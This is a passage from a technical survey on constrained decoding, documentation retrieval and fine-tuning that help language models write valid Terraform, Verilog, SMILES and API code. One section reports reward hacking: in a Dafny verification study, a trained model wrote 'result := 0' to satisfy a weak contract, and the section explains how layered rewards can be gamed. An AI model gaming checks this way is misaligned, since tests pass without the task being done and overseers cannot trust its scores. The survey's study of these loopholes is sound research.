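All these methods check one step at a time, so an early choice can leave only unlikely continuations, as it can under a grammar mask. In one of ChopChop's examples, a program declares a constant and later needs to change it. By the time the type rules block the change, the model has already committed to that approach, so it typically fills the space with comments or useless code.

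Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, apply the constraint to the whole output at once. Their method, GEN-C, works in four steps:

1. The model writes a complete draft without constraints.
2. For each position, GEN-C estimates how likely every other token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same.
3. Treating the positions as independent makes it feasible to apply the constraint exactly, so GEN-C draws new outputs near the draft that all conform.
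4. It weights these outputs to correct for the approximation and picks one according to the weights.

The result always conforms. As the number of samples grows, its distribution approaches the model's own distribution restricted to conforming outputs, which masking distorts.

Llama3-8B with GEN-C solved every puzzle in a test set of ten-blank Sudokus, while GPT-4o mini solved 44.9% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 26.2% without it. This is weak evidence about language models, since a proper Sudoku has only one solution and a solver could find it without a model.

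A test on finding the path with the lowest total weight across a map is more informative, because many paths are valid but few are optimal. A small neural network produced valid paths 76.6% of the time alone and 100% of the time with GEN-C. The share of optimal paths rose from 62.0% to 78.1%, so about 22% of the paths produced with GEN-C were valid but not optimal.

### Notations in which every string is valid

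Chemists have also changed the language instead of the decoding. SELFIES is a notation in which every sequence of symbols describes a chemically valid molecule. Its decoder reinterprets symbols that would break a rule. If a symbol specifies a double bond but the atom has room for only a single one, the decoder uses a single bond.

*How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* tested whether language models can use this guarantee. GPT-4 received a description of a molecule and ten worked examples. When it answered in SMILES, 89.9% of its strings were valid and 28.0% were the right molecule. When it answered in SELFIES, and a program deleted any symbols outside the notation, all of the strings were valid but only 17.9% were the right molecule. Accuracy was probably lower partly because SELFIES is far less common than SMILES in training text.

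The same study therefore lets models write SMILES and repairs the invalid strings afterwards. A tolerant parser skips faults such as an extra parenthesis, then converts the molecule to SELFIES, which removes impossible bonds, and back to SMILES. This raised the share of GPT-4's outputs that were valid to 100%, but the share that were correct rose only from 28.0% to 28.2%. About one in fifty repaired strings became the requested molecule, and the rest became valid but wrong answers.

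Repair helped much more when any member of a class was acceptable. GPT-3.5 wrote 100 strings that were meant to be acrylates, a family of compounds used in plastics. Repair raised the number of valid acrylates from 19 to 83.

*Enhancing deep chemical reaction prediction with advanced chirality and fragment representation* tested models on predicting the product of a reaction. With a notation called t-SMILES, 100.0% of the models' first answers were valid and 6.1% were correct. With ordinary SMILES, 96.3% were valid and 49.9% were correct.

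*Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) raises a stronger objection. According to Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link*, the study found that the model tends to assign low probabilities to invalid strings, so discarding them removes some of its weakest outputs. Forcing every string to be valid takes away this filter, makes learning harder, and narrows the range of molecules that the model explores.

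Later work on molecule design mostly agrees. *PROFIS* reports that SELFIES produced strained rings and other features rarely found in drugs, though it notes that low validity with other notations slows generation because the model needs more attempts. *Bidirectional reinforcement learning neural network for constrained molecular design* found that SELFIES outputs were further from the training data than SMILES outputs. It suggests that SELFIES is harder to learn because the same symbol can mean different things in different places.

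Two results suggest that higher validity need not lower quality. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, a simplified notation raised validity from 43.5% to 54.2%, while the valid outputs resembled the reference molecules about equally well (0.66 compared with 0.67 on a similarity scale). When the 2025 repair study added its repaired molecules to GPT-4's valid ones, the whole set's distance from the reference set fell from 0.41 to 0.31 on a standard measure. Some of that drop may come from the larger sample, which tends to reduce this measure.

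Skinnider's argument is strongest when generating attempts takes little compute and a program can discard the failures. When the specification requires one particular molecule, an invalid string is also a safer error than a valid string for the wrong molecule, because a parser will reject the invalid one.

### Who guarantees the rules?

Each method needs a person to write the rules, and its guarantee covers only those rules. Previti and colleagues assume that the user supplies a correct specification. If its author forgot that an i7 needs 16 GB, the solver would accept laptops that don't work. No solver can detect such an omission, so engineers who know the product have to find it.

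For programming languages, the compiler provides an independent check on the constraint software. Mündler and colleagues wrote 11,249 lines of Python for their subset of TypeScript, tested the code with about 400 unit tests, and frequently compared it with the official compiler. In the runs by Biagiola and colleagues, 0.69% of constrained outputs were invalid for reasons other than running out of time or tokens. The software thus rarely accepts an invalid program, and its main fault is that it rejects some valid ones.

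Rules about what a program should compute are harder to obtain. ChopChop could enforce equivalence to a correct program because the user had supplied that program and rules for rewriting it. Even with those rules, Nagy and colleagues found eight of 600 baseline outputs that a person could consider equivalent but that the rules could not prove equivalent.

Biagiola and colleagues advise designers who can't have both soundness and completeness to put soundness first, but their own results give reason to doubt this. The TOML grammar was complete but unsound, since it allowed duplicate keys, and it still helped the smaller models. The TypeScript rules were nearly sound but incomplete, and at the lowest temperature they lowered the scores of all six models. A compiler or other checker run afterwards can catch errors that loose rules let through, but it can't recover a correct program that strict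 rules kept the model from writing.

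## Does giving the model the documentation stop it inventing things?

Most libraries and cloud services have a manual that lists their functions and the parameters each one takes. Retrieval puts the relevant parts of that manual in the model's prompt.

### From a manual to a prompt

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, describe a plain version for Terraform:

1. A program splits the manual into chunks of up to 1,500 characters. Neighbouring chunks share 150 characters, so that details near a boundary keep some of their context.
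2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector of 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a request arrives, the same model turns it into a vector $q$ and scores each chunk's vector $d$ by the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \lVert d \rVert}$.
4. The program copies the five highest-scoring chunks into the prompt, and the model generates its output as usual.

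Other systems search by shared words instead, often using BM25, a formula that gives more weight to rare words. The entries can also be software packages, and the search can run again after a checker reports an error.

If $D$ is the retrieved text, the model samples from $p(y \mid x, D)$ instead of $p(y \mid x)$. This makes names that appear in $D$ more probable, but it doesn't reduce the probability of any other name to zero, so the model can still write one that doesn't exist.

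Documentation mainly helps with vocabulary and with signatures, meaning a function's name and the parameters it accepts. It helps less with the task and intent layers, because a manual explains what each resource does but not which one the user needs.

### What documentation fixed in Terraform

A Terraform script declares cloud resources, such as a database, and sets each one's arguments, some inside nested blocks. Nekrasov and colleagues had GPT-4o write scripts for 458 tasks from an existing benchmark, IaC-Eval, and validated them in two stages. Technical validation runs Terraform's own setup and planning commands against a local imitation of Amazon's cloud. For scripts that pass, intent validation uses a policy written for the task to check whether the planned infrastructure has the required resources and settings.

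The benchmark needed repairs before use. Only 59% of its reference scripts passed Terraform's planning command, and 117 of its 458 policies contained errors or rejected legitimate solutions.

Without documentation, 288 scripts failed technical validation, 46 more failed intent validation, and 124 passed both. To explain the failures, Nekrasov and colleagues classified errors by where they surfaced and by what was wrong with the script. Of the 774 technical errors, 94.5% broke the provider's schema (its list of permitted resources, arguments and blocks), 4% appeared at run time, and only 1.5% broke Terraform's syntax.

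| Type of failure | What the script does | Technical errors | Intent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual incorrectness | Uses something invalid, non-existent or outdated | 503 | 10 |
| Incompleteness | Leaves out something necessary | 205 | 12 |
| Contextual reasoning failure | Contradicts itself or doesn't suit the request | 54 | 20 |
| Structural deficit | Breaks the language's syntax | 12 | 0 |

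Most of the factual errors look like hallucinations. In 474 cases, the script used an argument, block or resource type that the provider doesn't support. Nekrasov and colleagues searched the provider's change log back to 2017 and found a record of deprecation for only 19 of them. They count the other 455 as invented, although a missing record doesn't prove that something never existed. By contrast, most wrong answers in Cipollone and colleagues' tests of Python libraries named real functions.

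Intent errors more often involved a real resource that didn't fit the request. When asked for a "serverless" cluster of Amazon's MSK messaging service with three broker nodes, GPT-4o declared an ordinary cluster, possibly because the request mentioned broker nodes.

Nekrasov and colleagues then compared plain retrieval with a version that uses a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. Their graph links each resource to its arguments, blocks and examples. The program retrieves five chunks as before, but uses them only to identify resources. It then looks up those resources in the graph and gives the model a structured summary of each, with the required arguments and blocks first.

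They also tried three extensions. The first selects the optional arguments and the example that best match the request. The second does the same using descriptions written by a language model, and the third adds every resource that the retrieved ones refer to. The table covers 457 tasks.

| Documentation in the prompt | Technically valid | Valid scripts that met the intent | Passed both | Average prompt tokens |
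|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 72.9% | 27.1% | 175 |
| Plain retrieval | 70.2% | 74.8% | 52.5% | 1,432 |
| Graph | 80.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% | 1,462 |
| Graph, matched options | 84.2% | 74.0% | 62.4% | 2,319 |
| Graph, model-written descriptions | 83.2% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 2,418 |
| Graph, linked resources | 80.3% | 75.2% | 60.4% | 3,517 |

The study's abstract gives 75.3% as the rate of technical validity, but in the results 75.3% is the share of valid scripts that met the intent. Its list of contributions gives the final success rate as 60.4%, which is the figure for the version with linked resources.

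The graph beat plain retrieval on technical validity with prompts of about the same length, so the gain came from how it selected and arranged the information. Factual errors fell from 502 without documentation to 136 with plain retrieval and 61 with the basic graph. The differences among the four graph versions were not statistically significant once all the methods were compared together. Linked resources helped with some complex requests but cluttered the prompts for simple ones.

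About a quarter of the valid scripts still failed to meet the intent, whatever the method. Model-written descriptions made many more scripts valid, so the number of correct scripts more than doubled, but the number that Terraform accepts but that build the wrong thing also roughly doubled, from 46 without documentation to 94.

The constant share hides one improvement, perhaps because the additional tasks that retrieval lets through to the second stage are harder than the ones that passed before. On the 134 tasks whose scripts were valid both with and without plain retrieval, retrieval significantly improved the fit with intent. The basic graph showed no such effect.

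Retrieval probably worked better in this test than it would with the provider's full manual, because the documentation covered only the 199 resource types in the benchmark and so gave the search fewer wrong entries to choose from. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably score higher without retrieval.

### Rare functions gain and common ones can lose

Giving a model the wrong documentation entry can do more harm than giving it none. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using 622 tasks that each required a call to one Amazon or Microsoft cloud function. (An API is the set of functions that software offers to other programs.) They classed a function as rare if it appeared at most ten times in a large public collection of code, and common if it appeared more than 100 times. They counted a call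 as valid if its arguments fitted the function's signature.

The search was deliberately imperfect. It returned one entry, which was the right one half the time. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

| Use of documentation | Common functions | Rare functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 93.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Always | 54.6% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Only when needed | 94.2% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

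GPT-4o already knew the common functions, and irrelevant entries led it away from correct answers. For rare functions it had less to lose.

Jain and colleagues retrieve documentation only when needed. Their system first lets the model write a call without documentation, then looks up the function's name in an index of real functions. It measures the model's confidence as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the name. If the name is missing from the index or the confidence is below 0.8, the system retrieves documentation. With GPT-4o, it did so for 3% of common functions and 51% of rare ones.

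Checking that a function's name is in the index is not enough, because a model can name a real function that is wrong for the task. In a test with the small model StarCoder2-3B, 46.1% of calls to rare functions were valid when the system always retrieved documentation, compared with 36.0% when it did so only for names missing from the index.

How much retrieval hurts performance on common functions depends on the quality of the search. For StarCoder2-3B, retrieval stopped hurting performance on these functions only when the search found the right documentation entry more than 80% of the time. Returning several entries instead of one also recovered part of the loss.

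*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used five documentation entries and a more accurate search, and retrieval helped even with the popular Python library Pandas. Across four models, the average share of tasks solved rose from 56% to 80%. On Ibis, a less common library, it rose from 19% to 57%, and to 74% when the prompt contained only the correct entry.

The model still confused similar entries. In one task that needed the function `starts_with`, the search also returned `ends_with`, and the model chose that. It solved the task when it saw only the entry for `starts_with`.

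### Signatures or examples?

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a documentation entry help StarCoder2-3B, always taking them from the correct entry. The model wrote valid calls 41.8% of the time without documentation, 53.2% with a description of the function, and 86.8% with only a list of required and optional arguments. The full entry raised this only to 88.8% and was 13 times as long as the list.

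Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their study of Python libraries. They removed one part of every documentation entry at a time, and removing the example code lowered the success rate by far the most. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 66% to 82% of tasks with complete entries, depending on the library, but only 22% to 39% without the examples. Removing the parameter list made little difference and sometimes helped slightly.

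The two studies measure different things. One tests whether the model gets the signature right, which takes little more than a list of arguments. Chen and colleagues ran the code and compared its result with the expected one. Their main test also favoured examples, because they made each task from an example in the documentation and left that example in the entry. The model could therefore copy the answer, and the search could match the code almost word for word.

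They therefore ran another test on 133 functions whose documentation entries showed a different example from the one in the task, and they gave the models the right entry directly.

| Model | No entry | Full entry | Entry without its example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% |
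| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% |

The example now made results worse for four of the five models. In one case, the task needed the setting `'SAME'`, but the model copied `'VALID'` from the example. It got the call right after Chen and colleagues added four more examples that showed both settings. The fifth model, the only reasoning model, could adapt an example to the task. A single unsuitable example may therefore do less harm with current models, though one small model is weak evidence.

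### From documentation to a mask

Even when the right entry is in the prompt, a model may not use it. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs with Hierarchical Dependency*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four small models on code from a project at Huawei. For functions defined within the project, the models hallucinated an average of 85% of the calls by their measure. Including a list of valid functions in the prompt reduced this only to 44%.

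Their system, MARIN, uses the list to constrain what the model can write. It analyses the project's source code, finds every function the program could call at the current position, and arranges their names in a tree of tokens. At each step, a mask allows only tokens that continue a name in the tree. A similar rule determines whether the call may contain arguments.

In one example, the program needs to check whether a simulated character will react to something. The correct function is `willReact`, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `getReact`, which doesn't exist, even though retrieval had supplied similar code from the project. The only real function there that starts with `get` is `getCurrentActivity`, so the mask would block `React` after `get`.

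The mask alone could then force the model to write `getCurrentActivity`, which exists but is wrong, through the same distortion that grammar masks cause. MARIN reduces this risk by also putting an outline of the related files in the prompt. With that outline, the model gave `will` a probability of about 99%.

Chen and colleagues tested MARIN with six models on Java projects from GitHub. The table averages their results for 221 calls that occur in the first half of a function.

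| Method | Calls counted as hallucinated | Exact match with the original call |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 70% | 25% |
| Retrieval of similar code | 56% | 38% |
| MARIN | 17% | 76% |

Most of the improvement came from the better context. Adding the mask to that context lowered the hallucination rate by another 11.5 points. MARIN added about 0.02 seconds per call, compared with roughly half a second or more for retrieval.

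The hallucination rates seem to also count calls to real functions that are wrong for the task, because for every model and method, the rate and the share of calls with the right name add up to between 100% and 104%. Counting these calls would explain how 17% of calls can still be "hallucinated" under a mask that allows only real names. The 44% in the Huawei test probably includes such errors too.

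MARIN needs source code to analyse. Pimparkhede, Kammakomati and colleagues (2024), in *DocCGen*, instead build the constraint from retrieved documentation. They tested it on Bash commands and on Ansible, a tool that configures servers from YAML files. Each Ansible task uses one of several thousand modules, each with its own schema.

DocCGen first finds the module whose description best fits the request. It then turns that module's schema into a template and masks any field name that the template doesn't allow. If the model opens a nested section, the template switches to the rules for that section. DocCGen also prevents the model from stopping before it has written every required field. The model fills in the values freely.

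The table shows results for StarCoder2 models fine-tuned on Ansible tasks. Their training data included either no examples of the test modules or a few.

| Setting | Right module | Conforms to the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen modules, 3B model alone | 25.1% | 4.4% |
| Retrieval fixes the module | 36.4% | 7.5% |
| Retrieval and mask | 36.4% | 58.8% |
| Seen modules, 7B model alone | 78.0% | 4.4% |
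| Retrieval fixes the module | 68.5% | 7.1% |
| Retrieval and mask | 68.5% | 53.0% |

The mask made far more outputs conform, but nearly two thirds of the outputs for unseen modules still used the wrong module. When the search picks a wrong entry, the mask forces the model to follow it, so some files conform to the wrong schema. For seen modules, the 7B model chose better on its own than the search did, so fixing the module in advance lowered the score by almost ten points. This resembles the harm that Jain and colleagues found with common functions, except that here the model cannot ignore the bad entry.

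### Missing and outdated entries

Retrieval can't supply documentation that doesn't exist. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) say hallucination is more likely with private code and proprietary functions, because models saw little or none of this code in training. Such projects often lack a detailed manual too. MARIN avoids this problem for functions whose source code is available.

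A documentation entry can also exist but not reach the prompt. Nekrasov and colleagues reviewed ten failed scripts from the graph version with matched options and traced 70% of the factual errors to resources that the search had not identified. Sometimes only part of an entry is missing. The basic graph listed an optional block called `secondary_artifacts` but not the argument required inside it, so the model added the block and left out the argument.

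Outdated entries are harder to notice because a deprecated resource may keep working for some time. In the Terraform study, ten of the 42 classified intent errors involved outdated or deprecated resources that had passed technical validation. The study's retrieval system used the manual for a single provider release, 5.90.0, so a user with a different release might get the wrong arguments.

Gaps in the documentation matter more when it also defines a mask that limits what the model can output. If the documentation omits a new function, the model may still have learned it in training, but the mask prevents the model from writing it.

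### Checking the answer against the documents

Engineering standards also go out of date. Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attributes 8% of the errors in an engineering design system to outdated standards. The system uses retrieval twice and answers questions on topics such as compliance and CAD model documentation.

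The model drafts an answer from retrieved documents. It then picks out each factual claim, writes a question that would test it, and answers the question from the documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, the system retrieves more documents and the model tries again. If the model still can't verify a claim, the system passes it to the user with a warning.

Joseph compared this combination with retrieval alone and with self-verification that relies only on what the model already knows. FActScore rates a text by how many of its individual claims a trusted source supports. Self-verification scored 55.9, retrieval 60.8 and the combination 71.4. Joseph reports a 28% improvement over self-verification, and the gain over retrieval is about 17%.

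Five mechanical engineers who rated 100 answers also preferred the combined system, giving it 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.8 for self-verification. But a FActScore of 71.4 means more than a quarter of the claims are unsupported, which is too many for a document that must fully comply with a standard.

The verifier is also a language model. Retrieved documents give it better evidence than its memory, but it can misread them, and Joseph attributes a further 6% of errors to misread CAD data. Kruthof's checklists show how poorly models can check their own work.

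## Does further training make models conform?

Unlike retrieval and masks, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its probabilities. It adjusts them so that conforming outputs become more likely even without a manual or a mask. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce examples of good outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs and a checker scores them.

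### Learning from examples and from scores

Supervised fine-tuning needs pairs of a request $x$ and a good output $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. This loss measures closeness to one particular text. It penalizes a correct script that lists its resources in a different order, and a token in a resource name counts no more than a token in a comment.

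Reinforcement learning needs only requests and a checker. Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026), in *TerraFormer*, train models to write Terraform with a layered reward. Its layers are Terraform's validation command, its planning command and the rules of a policy written for the task:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if validation fails} \\ 0.5 & \text{if validation passes but planning fails} \\ 1 + \dfrac{\text{rules passed}}{\text{total rules}} & \text{if planning succeeds.} \end{cases}$$

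The model writes several scripts for the same request, and training compares each script's score with the group's average. If four scripts score 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, the average is 1, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. If all four score 0, the model learns nothing from them. The middle layers and a round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand make such ties rarer. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

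### Training data built around error types

Yang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *HAVEN*, started from a list of the mistakes that models make in Verilog and designed a remedy for each group. They call all of these mistakes hallucinations, though most are ordinary errors by the definitions used here. Their system, HaVen, has three parts:

1. For misread truth tables, timing charts and state diagrams, HaVen rewrites the prompt before the model generates any code. A parser turns tables and charts into plain rules, such as "If a=0, b=0, then out=0", and the model itself describes state diagrams in words.
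2. For gaps in knowledge of Verilog and its conventions, the training data includes about 14,000 pairs modelled on textbook exercises and handmade examples. GPT-3.5 rewrote the requests to sound like those of hardware engineers, and a compiler filtered out broken code.
3. For faulty logic, scripts generated logical expressions with their input and output values and placed them in templates, which gave about 5,000 more pairs.

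The training set also contains about 43,000 ordinary pairs, each matching Verilog code from GitHub with a request for it written by GPT-3.5. The table compares three small models before and after the full training. The first results column covers 156 hand-written tasks, with one attempt at each. The other two cover the 29 tasks of the RTLLM benchmark, where a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

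| Model | Hand-written tasks: correct | RTLLM: valid syntax | RTLLM: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 18.2% → 51.3% | 86.2% → 95.4% | 31.0% → 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 30.2% → 57.3% | 93.1% → 92.8% | 44.8% → 66.0% |
| CodeQwen 7B | 22.5% → 61.1% | 86.2% → 92.8% | 41.4% → 62.2% |
| GPT-4, unmodified | 43.5% | 100.0% | 65.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder improved by 21 points on RTLLM with no gain in syntax, so training can improve how the code behaves as well as its syntax. On the hand-written tasks, the special data accounted for only 12.3 points of an average total gain of about 33, and the prompt rewriting added 3.6. Much of the rest probably came from the ordinary pairs.

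The prompt rewriting also works without training. On 44 tasks with tables, charts or diagrams, it seems to have raised GPT-4's score from 22.7% to 34.1%. (The published table has these labels the other way round, but the text and another table support this reading.)

### Hardware rewards and the shortage of tests

HaVen belongs to a fast-growing field. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, reviewed 102 papers, of which six date from 2023, 29 from 2024 and 66 from 2025. They count 34 training datasets, but few of the public examples include a testbench, which a simulator needs to score a circuit's behaviour.

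Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RTLSeek* that there are one thousand to several thousand public examples with testbenches. To get more from them, they train a model to write several different designs for each request. They start with supervised training on 5,167 pairs. They then use reinforcement learning, first on 3,570 descriptions without testbenches, rewarding variety among designs that parse, and then on 829 examples with functional checks. They report an improvement of over 40% on the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and worse results when they left out the variety reward or any stage.

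Simulation with a testbench checks only the cases the testbench includes. *VeriInteresting* (2026) describes formal proof as an alternative, but the proof requires a trusted design to compare the circuit with. *CovR* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to write the testbenches, with a reward for coverage, which measures how much of the circuit a simulation exercises. A testbench with high coverage can still contain wrong expected outputs.

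### Compiler feedback for controllers and cloud code

*Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (Haag, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes an early case from Siemens. Little controller code was available for training, so the team used GPT-4 to translate Python solutions into Structured Text. After supervised training on the translations and some library code, their 14-billion-parameter model went through nine rounds of feedback. In each round, it wrote 15 programs per request. A compiler rejected some, and GPT-3.5 judged the rest. The model was then trained to make the accepted programs more likely relative to the rejected ones.

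The share of programs that compiled rose from 7% to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. About 39% both compiled and had the right meaning, but this figure is less reliable because GPT-4 judged the meaning, using a prompt that let it tolerate minor mistakes. General models have since caught up on compilation. All eight in CycleBench did about as well or better, though on different tasks.

For TerraFormer, Jana and colleagues collected 279,410 Terraform configurations from GitHub and kept those for Amazon's cloud. When a configuration failed a check, a large commercial model used the error message to revise it, up to five times. The same model wrote a request and policy to match each configuration. The repairs cost about $15,000, compared with an estimated $5 million if human experts had made them.

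The table gives results on IaC-Eval, the benchmark that Nekrasov and colleagues used to test retrieval. The last column is the figure for scripts that passed planning minus the figure for correct scripts.

| Model | Passed validation | Passed planning | Correct | Passed planning but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 43.9% | 42.6% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| With supervised training | 60.7% | 57.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |
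| With reinforcement learning too | 75.1% | 72.9% | 31.4% | 41.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6% | 70.1% | 35.4% | 34.7% |

Training doubled the number of correct scripts, but it also produced many more that Terraform accepts but that fail the policy. About 43% of accepted scripts were correct both before and after reinforcement learning. Some of the scripts counted as wrong may be correct, because Nekrasov and colleagues found faulty policies in this benchmark.

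On two other test sets, TerraFormer beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 18.0% to 16.9% at writing new scripts and by 55.1% to 52.0% at editing scripts. Both sets came from the same pipeline as the training data, which favours TerraFormer, and its lead on new scripts is about eight tasks out of 704. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so these results don't show that a small trained model can beat a current large one.

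### Raising the score without doing the task

The layered reward can score a script that builds almost nothing above one that is nearly finished. The first gets at least 1 if it passes planning, even if it breaks every rule in the policy, while the second gets 0.5 if a single fault stops the planning command. A carelessly written policy makes this worse, because the model can earn the full 2 points without meeting requirements that the policy leaves out.

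*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar case. The model wrote programs in Dafny, a language in which each program has a formal contract and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets it. During training, the model's average score on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read some of the programs and found one that met its contract without solving the problem. The contract for this task, Cowbell Packing, required only that the result not be negative, so the model wrote `result := 0`, which the verifier correctly accepted.

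In another task, the contract contained a helper function that computed the remaining area of a farm, and the model just called it. The program gives the user the right answer, but this is a problem for training because the model was rewarded without learning to write the calculation.

Tan examined only five tasks at each checkpoint, so the share of the 58.1% that was hollow is unknown. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 available tasks and kept 1,149, dropping those with unfaithful contracts, obvious leaks or trivial solutions. On this harder set, the score rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training.

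A larger model did better when it could read the verifier's messages and try up to four times. Training raised its success rate from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract gives the starting rate as 9.7%, but that is the smaller model's final score from the previous experiment.

Designers can penalize the tricks they know about. Tan's later reward subtracts half a point if the model edits the contract or switches off the verifier. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write the contracts, gives zero for empty ones such as `ensures true`. These always verify, so they could otherwise outscore a serious attempt that fails.

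Rewards can still have unforeseen loopholes. Without the terms for format and length, RTLSeek's reward formula gives one working design 4 points (one for syntax, one for function, and two for variety), while four different designs that parse but don't work earn 5 in total. Zhang and colleagues adjust the balance between correctness and variety during training, which may prevent the model from exploiting this.

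### Whether specialised CAD models still pay

General models improve every few months, so a specialised model has to beat the current ones to be worth training. *CAD-WAM* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a model with only about 1.5 billion parameters, which builds a part one operation at a time. Each operation draws an outline, extends it into a solid, and adds the solid to the part or cuts it away. A CAD program executes the operation, and the model receives a numerical summary of the resulting shape before choosing the next operation. The model was also trained to predict that summary.

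They compared it with five other specialised models and four general ones on 7,962 parts. The general models received a description of the command language and, after each operation, three views of the part so far. Chamfer distance measures how far the generated part's surface is from the intended one, so lower is better. Overlap is 1 for identical parts. The last column uses the Euler characteristic, a number that depends on features such as holes.

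| Model | Invalid parts | Mean Chamfer distance | Median Chamfer distance | Overlap | Euler match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-WAM | 0.666% | 1.142 | 0.166 | 0.964 | 95.850% |
| CAD-Coder | 0.741% | 3.292 | 0.210 | 0.877 | 91.596% |
| cadrille | 2.529% | 3.391 | 0.218 | 0.843 | 86.706% |
| Text2CAD | 2.627% | 12.896 | 0.554 | 0.631 | 80.712% |
| CADFS-8B | 8.125% | 4.151 | 0.196 | 0.879 | 85.960% |
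| Pointer-CAD | 8.800% | 2.580 | 0.300 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.025% | 1.755 | 0.173 | 0.931 | 95.434% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.068% | 3.106 | 0.197 | 0.891 | 91.879% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.478% | 3.158 | 0.200 | 0.889 | 92.840% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 28.360% | 3.717 | 0.206 | 0.875 | 92.089% |

CAD-WAM also led on the remaining measures, which cover the largest deviations, surface directions and edges. It did worse only on validity, producing about 53 invalid parts while GPT-6 Astra produced two. The two models are almost equally accurate on the typical part, as the medians show. CAD-WAM's advantage comes mainly from producing fewer badly wrong parts.

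So specialised training still helped here, and with a model small enough to run cheaply. But GPT-6 Astra, which had no training for the task, beat the other five specialised models on every measure in the table. The test also favoured CAD-WAM, since the parts come from the same collection as its training data and use only one kind of operation. A specialised model can do much worse on shapes unlike those it was trained on, as Text2CAD did on the hardest shapes in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

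### Changing activations instead of weights

A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. In *MeltRTL*, Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2026) change these during generation without changing the weights. They ran 200 Verilog examples, some correct and some buggy, through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They recorded the output of each attention head, a component that carries information between positions in the text, and trained small classifiers to predict from that output whether the code was correct. They then chose the heads whose outputs gave the best predictions as the ones to modify.

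If $\tilde{x}$ is the model's internal state after a layer, MeltRTL replaces it with

$$x = \tilde{x} + \alpha \sum_{h} \sigma_h \theta_h,$$

where $\sigma_h$ is 1 for the selected heads and 0 for the others, $\theta_h$ points towards the activations typical of correct code, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

The share of correct designs rose from 45.3% to 60.0%, and the share that a tool could turn into a circuit rose from 85.3% to 96.0%. Generation took 27% longer. State machines, the hardest category, improved from 12.1% to 21.7%.

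These gains are probably overstated. Mashnoor and colleagues tried about 300 combinations of settings, and 60.0% is the best result, apparently selected on the same benchmark used to report it. The worst combination scored 33.7%, well below the unmodified model. Anyone applying the method to a new model would need a separate set of tests to find settings that help.

### New facts, new versions and no guarantee

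Fine-tuning may also encourage hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) trained a model on question-and-answer pairs and varied how many contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it made more errors on questions it could previously answer correctly. Stopping the training early reduced these errors.

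A DSL with little public code is full of unfamiliar names, so the concern applies here. In their work on HaVen, Yang and colleagues make the related claim that training on poorly matched requests makes models hallucinate, but they do not test it. The Terraform results suggest that the benefit can outweigh the harm. Validation rejects resource types and arguments that don't exist, and the share of scripts that passed it rose from 43.9% to 75.1%. TerraFormer's checkers may explain part of the difference, because they removed false examples before training and penalized invented names during it, while a set of trivia questions has no such filter.

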